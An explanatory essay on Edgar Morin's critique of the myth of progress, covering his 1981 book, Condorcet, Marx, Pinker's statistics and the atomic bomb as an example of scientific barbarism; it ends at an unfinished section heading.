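# Edgar Morin's critique of the myth of progress

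## What was the book of 1981, and which idea of progress did it attack?

In 1981 the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin (1921–2026) published *Pour sortir du XXe siècle* (roughly, "to get out of the twentieth century"). There and in later writings he attacked the myth of progress, the belief that history moves towards the better by itself, carried by reason, science and economic growth. He argued that no law of history guarantees progress, and that advances in science and technology can also bring regression and barbarism. Regression is the loss of something already gained, and barbarism is his word for cruelty and domination, both ancient and modern. Morin has a wide following in southern Europe and Latin America, where readers know him chiefly for his theory of complexity.

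Morin had once belonged to a movement built on a version of that belief. Born Edgar Nahoum in Paris, he joined the banned Communist Party and the Resistance as a young man during the German occupation. Zaretsky (2026) recounts in *Edgar Morin lived to 104 and became a towering Jewish intellectual* that "Morin" began as a garbled form of his Resistance pseudonym, "Manin". Morin started to distance himself from the Party in 1949, and it expelled him in 1951 over a magazine article. That year he also joined the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, where he could write about whatever he liked. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, in *Biography Edgar Morin*, treat *La Méthode* as his main work. Its six volumes, some 2,500 pages in all, appeared between 1977 and 2004. Morin died in Paris on 29 May 2026, aged 104.

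In *La Méthode*, Morin developed complex thought, a method that studies things in their context and keeps their opposed aspects in view together. In a 2005 talk published by Semaines sociales de France (2024), he traced the word "complex" to the Latin *complexus*, "woven together", and said that every event has a context, which itself sits inside a larger one. He cited Pascal's statement that one cannot know the parts without knowing the whole, or the whole without knowing the parts. The method also rejects the idea that causes run in only one direction. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales identify the recursive loop as the basic notion of the first volume. In a feedback loop, an effect acts back on its own cause; in a recursive loop, the effects also help produce what is being produced. They add that Morin treated order and disorder as opposed but dependent on each other. Two of the six volumes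 were out by 1980, and after those years of work on loops and disorder, Morin was unlikely to accept a description of history as a single rising line.

### The book and its editions

Fernand Nathan published the 380-page book in Paris in a series called "Dossiers 90". Seuil issued a paperback in November 1984, and the Spanish house Kairós published a translation by Jorge Fibla, *Para salir del siglo XX*, which is now out of print. The university library at Nantes catalogues "Où va le monde ?" ("Where is the world going?") as an extract from the 1981 volume. Éditions de l'Herne published it separately in 2007, and Flammarion reprinted it in *Sur la crise* (2020), after an essay on the concept of crisis. Unless Morin revised the text, the diagnosis in these later editions dates from 1981.

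*Pour entrer dans le XXIe siècle* ("to enter the twenty-first century"), published in 2004, may well be *Pour sortir du XXe siècle* renamed, since the titles mirror each other. The catalogues do not show whether it is. Open Library lists only the 1981 and 1984 editions of the earlier title, and the Nantes record has no link to the later one.

Cataloguers filed the paperback edition of *Pour sortir du XXe siècle* under forecasts of the twentieth century, "thought and thinking", and social evolution. The extract, with its question about where the world is going, belongs with the forecasts. A passage on independence of mind that Delorme (2018) quotes in *Edgar Morin et l'aventure du siècle* belongs under "thought and thinking". Morin writes there that people whom society has pushed to its margins, whether by their unorthodox ideas or by some accident of their lives (he mentions orphans, foreigners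 and homosexuals, among others), most easily see that they are not the centre of things. He calls marginality a useful but insufficient starting point for thinking independently. He adds that people who gain this independence, with the help of self-criticism, stop identifying with the centre of the world.

The passage bears on progress indirectly. People who believe that history improves by itself can easily see their own society as the furthest point history has reached, and therefore as the centre of history. Morin wanted readers to examine both their century and the beliefs through which they saw it.

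### Where the belief came from

Morin told the history of the belief in *Au-delà des Lumières* ("Beyond the Enlightenment"), an essay he signed as emeritus research director at the CNRS, and so wrote well after the book. The history is brisk and mostly French. After the Renaissance, faith and doubt, like reason and religion, opposed but also completed each other, and Morin places Pascal, who combined them, at the centre of that relation. Europe lost this balance in the eighteenth century, when reason gained the upper hand. Critical reason was turned against myths and religions, blindly in Morin's view, because its users could not see what was human in them. Reason was also used to build theories, which led to the idea of a universe that could be wholly understood. Morin illustrates this idea with the demon imagined by the astronomer Laplace, a mind powerful enough to know every past and future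 event.

In Morin's account, reason then took over the role of the God it had displaced. It became a kind of providence guiding humanity forward, and progress became "the inescapable law of history". Morin calls this belief a myth because it functions as a religion while its holders take it for a conclusion of reason. He does not mean simply that it is false, since he had just criticized the Enlightenment for missing the human content of myths. He used the phrase "myth of progress" in a February 1995 interview, published as *Entretien sur l'éducation* by Ardoino, Morin and Peyran Bonjan (2020), where he denied that history has rails leading to something better.

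Morin cites the cult of the Goddess Reason as evidence for the religious turn, and mistakenly says that Robespierre founded it. Robespierre opposed that cult and in 1794 set up a rival one, the cult of the Supreme Being. But the revolutionaries did worship Reason for a time, so the example still supports his point.

Morin did not think that everyone in the eighteenth century shared the belief. Rousseau held that civilisation also degrades people and suppresses capacities they would otherwise have. Morin thought this changed the question from how much humanity has gained to what it loses with each gain, a question he thought still mattered greatly in his own day. He also kept much of the Enlightenment. He wrote that its humanism had two sides, and he objected to the one that cast man as the master of nature. The other gave every human being equal dignity and led to the declaration of rights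 in 1789.

### Did Condorcet think progress automatic?

Morin attributes the inescapable law to one author, the Marquis de Condorcet. Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1794, while hiding during the Revolution. It appeared in 1795, after his death.

Morin's description fits the future Condorcet expected much better than the past he described. The *Sketch* includes a long relapse, when the conditions for progress went unmet for centuries. Condorcet blamed the triumph of Christianity for the decline of ancient science and philosophy, but he thought the sciences would not have declined if the ancients had known printing. Manuscripts were few and costly, so a ruling party could easily make them disappear.

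In his introduction, Condorcet wrote that progress might speed up or slow down but would never reverse, as long as the earth kept its place in the universe and no general upheaval deprived humanity of its faculties and resources. He believed that moral and political improvement would follow the natural sciences with the same certainty, because he thought social evils came from ignorance and error rather than human nature and would disappear once ignorance did.

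Morin is right that Condorcet thought future progress was assured, but Condorcet may not have thought it automatic. In the *Sketch*, people bring about progress by printing, teaching and arguing, so a defender of Condorcet could fairly object to the words "by itself". Morin's main complaint still holds, because he attacked the certainty of progress, and the only exception Condorcet allowed was a cosmic accident.

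### Marx and the schoolteachers

According to Morin, Marx revived the belief in progress by changing how progress was supposed to happen. It would come through class struggle rather than in a straight line. The exploited majority would free itself and create a classless society, while industrial growth brought abundance. In *La pensée socialiste en ruine*, an essay that first appeared in *Le Monde* in 1993, Morin stressed that Marx considered this outcome scientifically assured. In *Au-delà des Lumières*, he again interprets the belief as religion, with the industrial proletariat as the messiah, the revolution as the apocalypse, and the classless society as the promise.

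The comparison of Marxism to a faith is old and contestable. A Marxist can reply that a theory is not a faith just because it resembles one, and that Marx's economic arguments have to be answered as economics. The comparison works better as an account of why people kept believing after the predictions had failed. Morin could describe that from experience, and his 1959 book *Autocritique* is about his own adherence to the Party and the self-deception that went with it.

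The third version was milder and, in France, more widely held. The secular republicans of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries wanted no further revolution and put their trust in schools. Their village teachers, rivals of the village priests, taught that reason, science and education bring progress. They thought it obvious that reason could only advance and that science and education could only do good. Morin was fond of these republicans, though he rejected their belief that progress was guaranteed. In the interview with Ardoino and colleagues, he called the teachers of the early Third Republic missionaries who wanted knowledge to benefit both the person and society, and he regretted that the profession had since narrowed to the image of the civil servant.

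Condorcet believed that enlightened minds moved history forward, Marx that the working class did, and the republicans that science and schools did. The belief in progress was strong because someone who lost faith in one of these could turn to another. An opponent therefore has to deal with all of them.

### What had weakened the belief by 1981

Morin had already tried to do so in an interview with the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans, published in Spanish in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* (1975). *The Limits to Growth* prompted the interview. In that 1972 report, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to argue that population and industry could not keep expanding forever on a finite planet.

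Oltmans asked whether such warnings might reverse the trend. Morin said that they might, but he dated the awakening earlier, to the years between 1968 and 1970, when a romantic back-to-nature movement met a new science that studied the environment as an organised whole. He also thought that most people had focused on the wrong problem. Pollution was a local symptom, and engineers could deal with much of it. A clean engine, for example, would solve the problem of exhaust fumes within a few years. He did not expect energy to run out either, because people could draw on the sun and the oceans. He was alarmed instead that nothing kept economic development under control. Societies relied on the rate of growth itself to regulate it, assuming that more growth would solve their financial and even their moral problems, but this had thrown everything out of regulation. Everyone knew that the arms industry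 threatened life, he argued, but nobody had suspected that peaceful industries did too.

Morin welcomed the report as the first attempt to feed a computer with data about humanity as a whole, and he was pleased that a revered institution of modern science had lent its prestige to the cause. But he thought it plainly inadequate as a study and valuable only as an alarm. He called its remedy, "no growth", an anti-myth as irrational as the myth of growth it was meant to fight. Both rest on what he described as a double reduction. People first reduce human development, which is rich and rather mysterious, to economic development, and then reduce economic development to growth statistics. Those who demand zero growth still rely on the same statistics. He added that the idea came from a purely Western point of view, and that poor countries would see in it a wish, perhaps unconscious, to keep the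 existing order of power and privilege.

Morin's complaint that the MIT team had prescribed a stationary world is unfair, because it fits the slogan better than the report. The team wanted population and physical capital to stop growing, but said expressly that activities which use few resources and do little damage could keep expanding. Morin's point about the double reduction is stronger, and it applies beyond the report because it explains how economic growth came to stand for progress in general.

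Later in the interview, Morin discussed the groups once expected to bring progress. He said the belief that science could solve everything had peaked at the end of the nineteenth century, with the writer Ernest Renan's book on the future of science. Einstein could still address humanity as a prophet, like Moses, but within a few years Oppenheimer was a Jeremiah, lamenting that men of power had turned physics into a bomb. By the 1970s, Morin said, scientists were like Job on his dunghill, aware that their marvellous inventions had turned out badly for the species. People in the eighteenth century had looked to intellectuals for light, but nobody did any longer. The working class still mattered a great deal in what he called the dialectic of progress, but it did not provide that light either. He observed that its champions worked tirelessly to teach workers their theory, which he took as a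 sign of how little they trusted it.

The interview is good evidence of what Morin had stopped believing six years before the book, but much weaker evidence of what the public believed. He was generalising from his own circle when he told Oltmans that nobody believed in intellectuals any more, and he offered no figures. He also lacked a replacement for the beliefs he had given up. He concluded that there is no privileged class, race or people, so a change of direction would need a new international movement, unlike any existing party. He expected the young to start it, along with people at the edges of society who were trying to escape their class or caste, perhaps including some scientists.

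## Why did Morin think that progress is not guaranteed?

The 1981 book's wording on progress is hard to find outside the volume, but one sentence that has circulated in Portuguese translation bears on the question indirectly. Morin writes that demanding truths need no victories and resist for the sake of resisting. He evidently did not expect the truth to win in the end, as someone who trusted history to improve by itself would. He had given his reasons the year before, in a talk at the European Forum in Alpbach, Austria, in September 1980. *Science avec conscience* (Morin, 1990) reprints the talk as "L'idée de progrès de la connaissance" ("The idea of progress in knowledge"). The collection first appeared in 1982 and Morin revised it for the 1990 edition, so a few phrases may be later than the talk.

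### The argument of 1980

Morin began by asking whether people's notion of progress is itself progressive. They picture progress as accumulating along a line, with quality improving as quantity grows. His example was economic growth, which he had already refused to equate with human development in the interview with Oltmans. He added that the quantity of goods can rise while the quality of life does not, and that past a threshold growth may produce more nuisance than well-being.

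People also assume that progress means more order and that disorder means regression. Morin thought that physics had put this in doubt more than a century earlier. According to the second law of thermodynamics, energy degrades as it turns into heat, which Ludwig Boltzmann showed to be the disordered motion of molecules. Yet the universe seems to have begun in an explosion, and its atoms, molecules and stars formed as it flew apart. Organisation and dispersal are part of the same process, and even the stars, the most organised things in the universe, eventually burn out or explode. Living individuals and species die too, and Morin called the history of life a "hecatomb", or mass slaughter, of species.

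Some of those species had adapted marvellously to one environment, and the same adaptation killed them off when that environment changed. For Morin, they showed that a one-sided advance can hide a fatal weakness.

Finally, Morin said that the harmful by-products of an advance can at some point become its main products and wipe out the advance.

### When the by-product becomes the main product

An invented example, which is not Morin's, shows how this could happen. Suppose a society at level of development x gets benefits worth 10x and suffers harms worth x². Its net gain is then 10x − x².

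| Level of development (x) | Benefit (10x) | Harm (x²) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | 144 | −24 |

At the start the harm is a tenth of the benefit, and most people would call it a side effect. The net gain peaks at 25 when x is 5. After that, each further step does more harm than good. Going from 5 to 6, for example, adds 10 to the benefit and 11 to the harm. But the total benefit exceeds the total harm until x reaches 10, where they are equal. Beyond 10 the society is worse off than if it had never developed. Morin's threshold, past which growth produces more nuisance than well-being, could be either 5 or 10. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore disagree about a society at level 8 and both be right, since it is much better off than it was at the start but has been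 getting worse since level 5.

To find out where a real society stands, one would have to measure benefits and harms in a common unit, but there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a longer life against a lost forest. One would also need to know how much benefit and harm the latest step added, because totals alone do not show whether the peak has passed. Some harms appear decades later, and one would have to attribute them to the step that caused them.

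The curves can also move. If a cleaner technology halved the harm at every level, the peak would shift from 5 to 10, and the net gain there would be 50. Morin allowed for this when he told Oltmans that a clean engine would solve the problem of exhaust fumes. So the argument establishes only that a by-product can take over.

### Neither automatic progress nor inevitable decline

Morin complained that people swing between a euphoric belief in automatic, endless progress and a gloomy belief that there is only decay. He rejected both because each leaves out half of what happens. Stars and living things form even as the universe's energy degrades.

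Morin asked instead for progress in the idea of progress. He wanted people to stop thinking of progress as linear, simple, assured and irreversible, and to make self-criticism part of the idea. He called progress complex because it involves uncertainty and may decay, and therefore involves a struggle against that decay. People have to protect gains that can decay, but they have no reason to do so if they think those gains are irreversible.

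Most of the talk applies this to knowledge. Specialists learn more and more, but they cannot communicate with one another, so general knowledge shrinks. Morin gave the example of chimpanzees. Researchers used to test them in isolated cages, which could not reveal abilities that the animals show only when they live together in freedom. Jane Goodall, a former typist, discovered far more by patiently watching them in the wild. This is one of his better examples because the loss is specific and researchers repaired it by changing their method. Morin held to the general thesis for the rest of his life. In *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée*, Morin (2024) still maintained that progress in knowledge had brought about a regression of thought.

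Morin also counted discovering one's own ignorance as real progress. Physicists had learned that the universe is neither fixed nor eternal, and so no longer knew where it came from or where it was going. In the CNRS Le Journal interview *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*, he denied that this made him a sceptic. He said that knowledge keeps its value even when it leads people to see how much they do not know, and that he had not written *La Méthode* to end in scepticism.

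### Against Marx's certainty

In his 1993 essay on socialism, Morin rejected Marx's claim to scientific certainty about progress. He argued that the sciences provide only local certainties, and that a theory is scientific only if it can be refuted. Marx had also thought that the world was deterministic and that he had found the laws of its development. Morin answered that the physical, living and human worlds all evolve through order and disorder, with accidents and unexpected forks. He thought history moves through deviations, some of which gain strength and become trends, rather than advancing on a broad front.

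The point about refutation is weaker than it looks, because refutable theories can make reliable predictions, as astronomers' predictions of eclipses show. A Marxist could claim the same standing for a theory of history if it had a similar record, but Marx wrongly expected revolution in the most industrialised countries. Another of Morin's arguments, which he called the ecology of action, does not depend on the status of Marx's theory. He argued that every act escapes the intentions of the person who performs it, enters a web of interactions, and may bring about the opposite of what that person wanted. Even a party with a correct theory could therefore not be sure of steering history where it wished.

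Morin thought that socialists could still hope without believing that progress is guaranteed. Giving up that guarantee, he wrote, means recognising that progress is uncertain and fragile, and people who give up the best of worlds can still want a better one. Whether they get it depends on awareness, will, courage and luck. He supported this with the claim that most of the brain's possibilities remain unused, which is uncomfortably close to the popular myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. His argument doesn't need this claim, because societies have changed deeply before, and that is reason enough to think that they could do so again. He evidently remained satisfied with the essay, since he published nearly the same text in Spanish twenty-five years later, in *Fundadores de esperanza* (Morin, 2018).

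In the essay, Morin also explains what he meant by quality of life, which he had left vague in the 1980 talk. He argued that industry had raised living standards, but that the machine's logic of timing and specialisation had spread from factories to offices and even to leisure. He thought city life had brought loneliness as well as freedom, as old ties of solidarity broke, and that markets had moved into areas where people used to give or help for nothing. These complaints are familiar, and most could in principle be measured, though Morin did not try to do so.

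In *Les sept savoirs nécessaires à l'éducation du futur*, a later book on education, Morin wrote that the twentieth century had discovered the loss of the future, by which he meant that the future is unpredictable. Economic and social forces shape history, but accidents keep diverting it, which undermines predictions of doom as much as it undermines Marx's predictions.

### Does entropy have any bearing on history?

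The second law holds for isolated systems, which exchange neither energy nor matter with their surroundings. The Earth, however, takes in sunlight and gives off heat, and that flow allows organisms and cities to build up order for as long as the Sun shines, which should be several billion years. On the scale of human history, the law therefore does not push events towards either progress or decline. The word "disorder" also changes its meaning in the argument. In Boltzmann's physics, it refers to the number of molecular arrangements compatible with the same overall state. A general strike is not disorder in that sense, and a concentration camp can be very orderly. Some of Morin's astronomy was shaky too. He told his audience that the Sun had probably died and re-formed three or four times, whereas astronomers think it formed once, from gas that contained the debris of earlier stars.

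Morin gave reasons for not taking the physics too literally. In a 1978 talk on technology, also in *Science avec conscience*, he denied treating society as an organism, because people have an autonomy that cells lack. Demorgon (2008), in *Avec Morin, du cosmos à l’humain*, quotes him as saying that nature has less disorder than humanity because it is much more strongly regulated. If that is right, human disorder has human causes, and entropy cannot explain it.

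In Morin's example from physics, the formation of stars, order and dispersal arise together. This is a counterexample to the common assumption that progress must consist of order driving out disorder, but it is not evidence about whether the next century will be better or worse than this one. His example of specialised species is more relevant to history because it involves a mechanism, natural selection, which fits a species to present conditions and not to future ones. A country that depends on a single crop runs a similar risk, but its farmers may foresee a change in conditions and plant something else, which no species can do.

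### Could any evidence refute the claim?

In the 1980 talk, Morin said that progress is always accompanied by its opposite, and he called the link between them quite mysterious. Because he said "always", no event could count against the claim, since anyone who looks long enough will find some bad consequence of any event. For example, the World Health Organization announced the eradication of smallpox in May 1980, four months before the talk. A defender of the claim could point to larger populations, or to the stocks of the virus that two laboratories still keep.

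Morin recognized this fault in others. Later in the same talk he described closed theories in which everything has been foreseen. He gave the example of party newspapers, where events always appear to confirm the party line because the papers leave out those that do not. In articles for *Le Monde* in January 1982 he repeated that scientific theories are changeable and open to refutation, a standard that his own "always" does not meet.

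The claim can be tested for a specific by-product over a specific period, and the results are mixed. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, emissions of six common air pollutants in the United States fell by more than three quarters in the fifty years after 1970, while the economy more than tripled. Global carbon dioxide emissions, however, have continued to rise with economic output.

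To deny that progress is guaranteed, Morin only has to show that societies can lose what they have gained, not that they always do. One clear case is enough, such as Germany's loss of its democracy in 1933.

### The statistical case for progress

A different challenge to Morin's critique comes from people who measure living conditions. By the usual historical estimates, about four children in ten died before the age of five in 1800. The United Nations puts the share at 9.3 per cent in 1990 and 3.7 per cent in 2023. It also estimates that life expectancy at birth rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 in 2024. The share of people in extreme poverty, by the World Bank's current line of three dollars a day, fell from more than 40 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2025.

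The psychologist Steven Pinker gathered dozens of such trends in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), covering wealth, safety, democracy and happiness as well as health, and credited them to people who applied reason and science to human welfare. He too starts from the second law of thermodynamics. He argues that things fall apart if left alone, so we should expect poverty and disease and need to explain how people escaped them.

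Pinker agrees with Morin that progress is not guaranteed, though he was not responding to him. He denies that progress happens by itself, and he accepts that solutions create new problems, which people then have to solve. He therefore does not believe in the myth of progress as Morin defined it. But Pinker thinks the gains so far have been far larger than the losses, while Morin thought the losses might cancel out the gains.

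Morin came closest to replying in an October 2024 article for *Le Nouvel Obs*, though he did not mention the statistics. Morin (2024) granted that techniques had undeniably progressed since the first prehistoric tools. But comfort, entertainment and travel, he wrote, had reached only part of society, often a minority, and no moral progress had accompanied them. He also wrote that AIDS and Covid had shown how powerless science was to eliminate bacteria and viruses. That claim is hard to reconcile with the eradication of smallpox.

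The remark about minorities may be fair about travel, but it is wrong about survival, because child mortality has fallen in every region of the world. Morin had in effect conceded this long before, when Morin and Kern (1993) acknowledged in *La agonia planetaria* that hygiene and medicine had reduced child mortality in poor countries. They treated this as part of the problem of population growth, which seems an odd way to classify fewer child deaths, and that growth has been slowing. The United Nations estimates that women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024.

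Morin could make a stronger argument with "quantophrenia", a term he took from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin in the 1980 talk. It means the habit of seeing only quantities and losing sight of qualities. Mortality tables do not record loneliness or the tyranny of the clock, which is a good objection to anyone who treats them as a complete account of human life. But hardly anything matters more to the quality of life than having one's children survive, and to outweigh that Morin would have had to show that other things had got worse, and by how much.

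His complaint about morals has the same gap. In the 2024 article Morin allowed only partial and provisional advances in understanding and solidarity amid a general regression, and offered no measure of either. Pinker had offered some in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which reported that homicide rates in western Europe had fallen at least tenfold since the Middle Ages. His evidence on war is less secure. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that very large wars are too rare for the decades since 1945 to establish a trend.

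Morin's argument is stronger when it concerns the future. Morin (2020), in *Festival de incertidumbres*, wrote during the first Covid lockdown that all the twentieth-century forecasts which projected present trends forward had collapsed. "All" is again an overstatement, since United Nations demographers projected in 1958 that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But the pandemic did reduce global life expectancy by about 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021. Life expectancy recovered within about two years, and a defender of progress can fairly cite that too. A long upward trend is good evidence of what people have achieved but much weaker evidence about a kind of disaster that has not happened yet, just as the past success of Morin's over-specialised animals would not have shown whether they could survive a change in their surroundings.

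## How can science and technology bring about barbarism?

Morin thought that scientists' ordinary work had made possible the worst kind of disaster. In "Pour la science" ("For science"), his January 1982 articles for *Le Monde*, he praised scientific knowledge for its discoveries but observed that it had also produced the threat of annihilation. He called science ambivalent, meaning that its benefits and dangers come from the same source and nobody can separate them into a good science and a bad one.

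### From the laboratory to the state

Morin began with the experiment, in which a researcher puts an object or an animal in artificial conditions and varies them to see what happens. This is already manipulation, and researchers who get better at it acquire more ways of controlling matter and living things. Engineers turn these into techniques and build particle accelerators and radio telescopes, which researchers use to discover more. In his 1990 preface to *Science avec conscience*, he called the result technoscience, meaning science and technology joined so closely that each drives the other.

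Methods developed for research can later serve other purposes. In his 1978 talk on technology, Morin said that scientists manipulate in order to verify, but that once society adopts their methods, people increasingly verify in order to manipulate. A researcher who torments rats or monkeys may sincerely believe he does it only for knowledge, while contributing to methods that others will use for control.

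This account fits physics and chemistry better than some other sciences. Astronomers cannot manipulate the planets, and Darwin worked largely by collecting and comparing. Inventions have also preceded the science that explains them. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines a century before Sadi Carnot explained, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. But Morin's argument requires only that science and technology now speed each other up, whichever came first.

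Society and the state are also part of the feedback loop. Morin wrote that researchers in the seventeenth century were amateurs at the edge of society, and philosophers as much as scientists. Science has since become a massive institution at the centre of society. Governments and companies fund it, and their programmes and grants influence what researchers study. Morin drew the circuit as science → technology → society → state, with effects also running the other way. He added that the state and industry use the powers that research gives them without being guided by the scientific spirit.

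A single laboratory usually holds too little knowledge to give anyone much power. Morin described power as lying "in crumbs" among researchers until economic and political authorities gather it up again. A ministry or a large firm can combine hundreds of results that their discoverers could never have combined, so scientists have no control over the power they produce.

### Three things that grow with their opposites

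Morin concluded that ignorance grows along with knowledge, that the harms of science grow along with its benefits, and that scientists become more powerless as science becomes more powerful.

Morin blamed the growth of ignorance on specialisation. In 1980 he complained that specialists lose sight of the whole. He added in 1982 that non-specialists give up thinking about the world, life and society, and leave these subjects to scientists, who have neither the time nor the concepts to deal with them. Meanwhile, knowledge goes into databanks for institutions, above all the state, to process, and fewer people reflect on it or discuss it. Morin feared that this could end in a new obscurantism.

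In a discussion printed in the 1990 edition, Morin argued that experts were also taking decisions away from citizens, although experts are competent only in problems that someone has already solved. As an example, he said that President Mitterrand had consulted economists of every school for a year, and that they all agreed on one point, that the dollar could not rise above five francs. Early in 1985 it passed ten. Economists are easy to criticize, however, and other experts have made progress on new problems. Virologists isolated the virus that causes AIDS in 1983, two years after doctors first described the disease.

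Morin wrote that scientific progress creates as many enslaving or deadly possibilities as beneficial ones. His examples in 1982 were nuclear energy, genetic engineering and brain chemistry, which might one day allow people to interfere with one another's feelings and thoughts. He did not count the possibilities, and it is hard to see how he could have. But progress is ambivalent if the same discovery leads to both benefits and harms, even if their numbers are unequal.

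People can sometimes separate the benefits of a scientific discovery from its dangers when they apply it. Hospitals carry out tens of millions of scans a year with technetium-99m, a radioactive substance whose parent material comes from splitting uranium in reactors. For decades the producers used highly enriched uranium, which can also be used to make a bomb. Engineers then redesigned the process, and by 2023 the main producers had switched to low-enriched uranium, which cannot. The change separated one benefit of fission from one danger, although fission itself can still be used for good or harm. Morin's claim that benefits and dangers are inseparable therefore seems right about discoveries but too strong about their applications.

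### Old and new barbarism

In *Penser la barbarie européenne*, Morin (2022) traces barbarism chiefly to conquest and domination, citing slavery, colonisation, religious persecution and the Nazi and Soviet camps, so a dangerous discovery is not in itself barbarism. He does not think civilisation simply drives barbarism out. The Romans sacked Corinth and annihilated Carthage, yet their conquests led to an empire that absorbed Greek culture and, in 212, extended citizenship across its territory. Morin insists that the later achievement does not justify the earlier cruelty.

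Morin thinks civilisation produces barbarism because it gives people the means and the ambition to dominate others. It also counters barbarism by giving the victims ideas with which to resist. Europeans conquered much of the world, and colonised peoples then used the European ideas of human rights and the rights of nations to free themselves. Morin calls humanism and universalism antidotes that Europe produced to its own barbarism.

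Civilisation cannot be the only source of barbarism. At Crow Creek in South Dakota, archaeologists found the remains of nearly 500 villagers. Attackers with no state or empire had killed and mutilated them in the fourteenth century. Large states have added scale and organisation, which matter most to the modern kind of barbarism Morin had in mind.

In 1993 Morin and Kern distinguished the old forms of barbarism, which were as virulent as ever, from a new technical, scientific and bureaucratic form, which they called "anonymous and manipulative". It spreads when people apply the logic of machines to one another and value human beings for speed, predictability and other things that can be calculated. Morin also complained about this logic in his essay on socialism. Each official deals with only part of the problem, and nobody feels responsible for the outcome.

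One of their examples of this narrow rationality is the French contaminated blood affair. In 1985 the national transfusion centre went on supplying haemophiliacs with clotting products that its managers knew to be contaminated with HIV, partly to use up stocks. Doing so did not require any hatred of the patients. The case is more convincing than that of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the deportations to Auschwitz, which Morin had used in a text added to *Science avec conscience* in 1990. Morin followed Hannah Arendt, who had described Eichmann as an ordinary bureaucrat, but historians have since drawn on Eichmann's recorded conversations in Argentina to show that he was a convinced Nazi, proud of what he had done.

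The new barbarism requires domination, as the old one did, because machine logic alone does not explain the cruelty. Morin and Kern also find machine logic in fast food, but a hamburger chain may be dreary without being barbaric, since its customers can eat somewhere else. The haemophiliacs depended on the transfusion centre and did not know what its managers knew.

### From fission to Hiroshima

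The atomic bomb was Morin's main example, though he told its history only in fragments. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot in Paris to keep further results secret, but Joliot's group published them.

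Szilard then drafted the letter of August 1939 in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The letter asked only for official contact with the physicists and for faster experiments. Morin mistakenly writes that Einstein asked for a thermonuclear bomb, which is a later and different weapon, but he is right that the most famous scientist of the age helped to involve the government.

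In 1942 the US Army took charge of the work as the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about two billion dollars. That December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor as an experiment, and engineers soon built much larger ones to make plutonium. This is a clear case of the reversal Morin described, from manipulating in order to verify to verifying in order to manipulate. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, told people only what they needed for their own jobs, so most did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Groves kept them ignorant deliberately, for secrecy, and their ignorance was not an accidental result of specialisation. After the war the government kept funding nuclear research, and laboratories it had set up for the bomb became permanent.

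By June 1945 Germany had surrendered. Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a report dated 11 June. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. An official committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and the government followed that recommendation. On 6 August an American crew dropped a bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

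Scientists were able to start the atomic bomb project but not to stop it. In 1939 they offered the state a new power, and in 1945 some of them asked it not to use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its own effort, but his departure did not slow the work. Seen this way, Morin's 1990 statements that scientists are wholly dispossessed of the powers they create and that they are active in military policy can both be true.

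But the scientists disagreed among themselves. In mid-June, four leading physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The phrase "the powerlessness of scientists" does not quite describe this, because Franck's group lost the argument partly to its own colleagues.

Morin considers Hiroshima a new barbarism that used scientific advances to eliminate part of humanity. He rejects the defence that the bomb saved lives, and says its defenders deliberately inflated their estimate that a longer war would have killed two million people, half a million of them American. The historian Barton Bernstein supported part of this in 1986. He found that in June 1945 American planners had expected an invasion to kill at most about 46,000 Americans, though other historians dispute how much weight that estimate deserves.

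Morin also thinks contempt was a decisive factor in the bombing of Hiroshima, because President Truman and many other Americans saw the Japanese as subhuman. Two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman did write that one has to treat a beast as a beast. Yet Roosevelt had begun the atomic bomb project out of fear of Germany, and Allied bombers had burned German cities too. Contempt may have made the decision easier, but Morin does not show that it was decisive. If he is right, Hiroshima combined the two kinds of barbarism, because people acted on an old hatred with new technology.

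### Is politics to blame?

In "Pour la science", Morin argued that scientists who blame politicians avoid facing how science, technology, society and politics act on one another. He said that researchers see science as pure and disinterested, technology as able to serve the best or the worst ends, and politics as corrupting the use of science. On this view, a physicist could argue that splitting a nucleus is neither good nor evil, and that politicians chose to bomb a city.

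That may explain why scientists like the excuse, but it does not show that the excuse is false. The history of the atomic bomb is a better reply. Physicists approached the government first, and many later depended on it for their work, so there is no clear line between innocent science and guilty politics. Individuals can still differ in their responsibility, since Hahn did not make Truman's decision, even if both men belonged to the same chain of events.

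In a 1982 text on the responsibility of researchers, Morin said that the problem of how to divide the blame had no solution yet. He described scientists as serving at least two gods, one that demands they sacrifice everything to the thirst for knowledge and another of civic and human duty. He thought that humanity had not noticed itself crossing the limit beyond which knowledge brings mass death, because the limit could not be seen in advance. He also rejected as a simplification the view that science is merely the ideology of a class.

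In "Pour la science", Morin described human control over nature as at once mad and too tightly controlled. States control research closely, but there is no authority above them. Franck's group had reasoned similarly when it hoped for an international agreement on atomic weapons. Morin wanted citizens to gain control over the state, and scientists to regain control over science by reforming how they think.

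### The biologists who stopped

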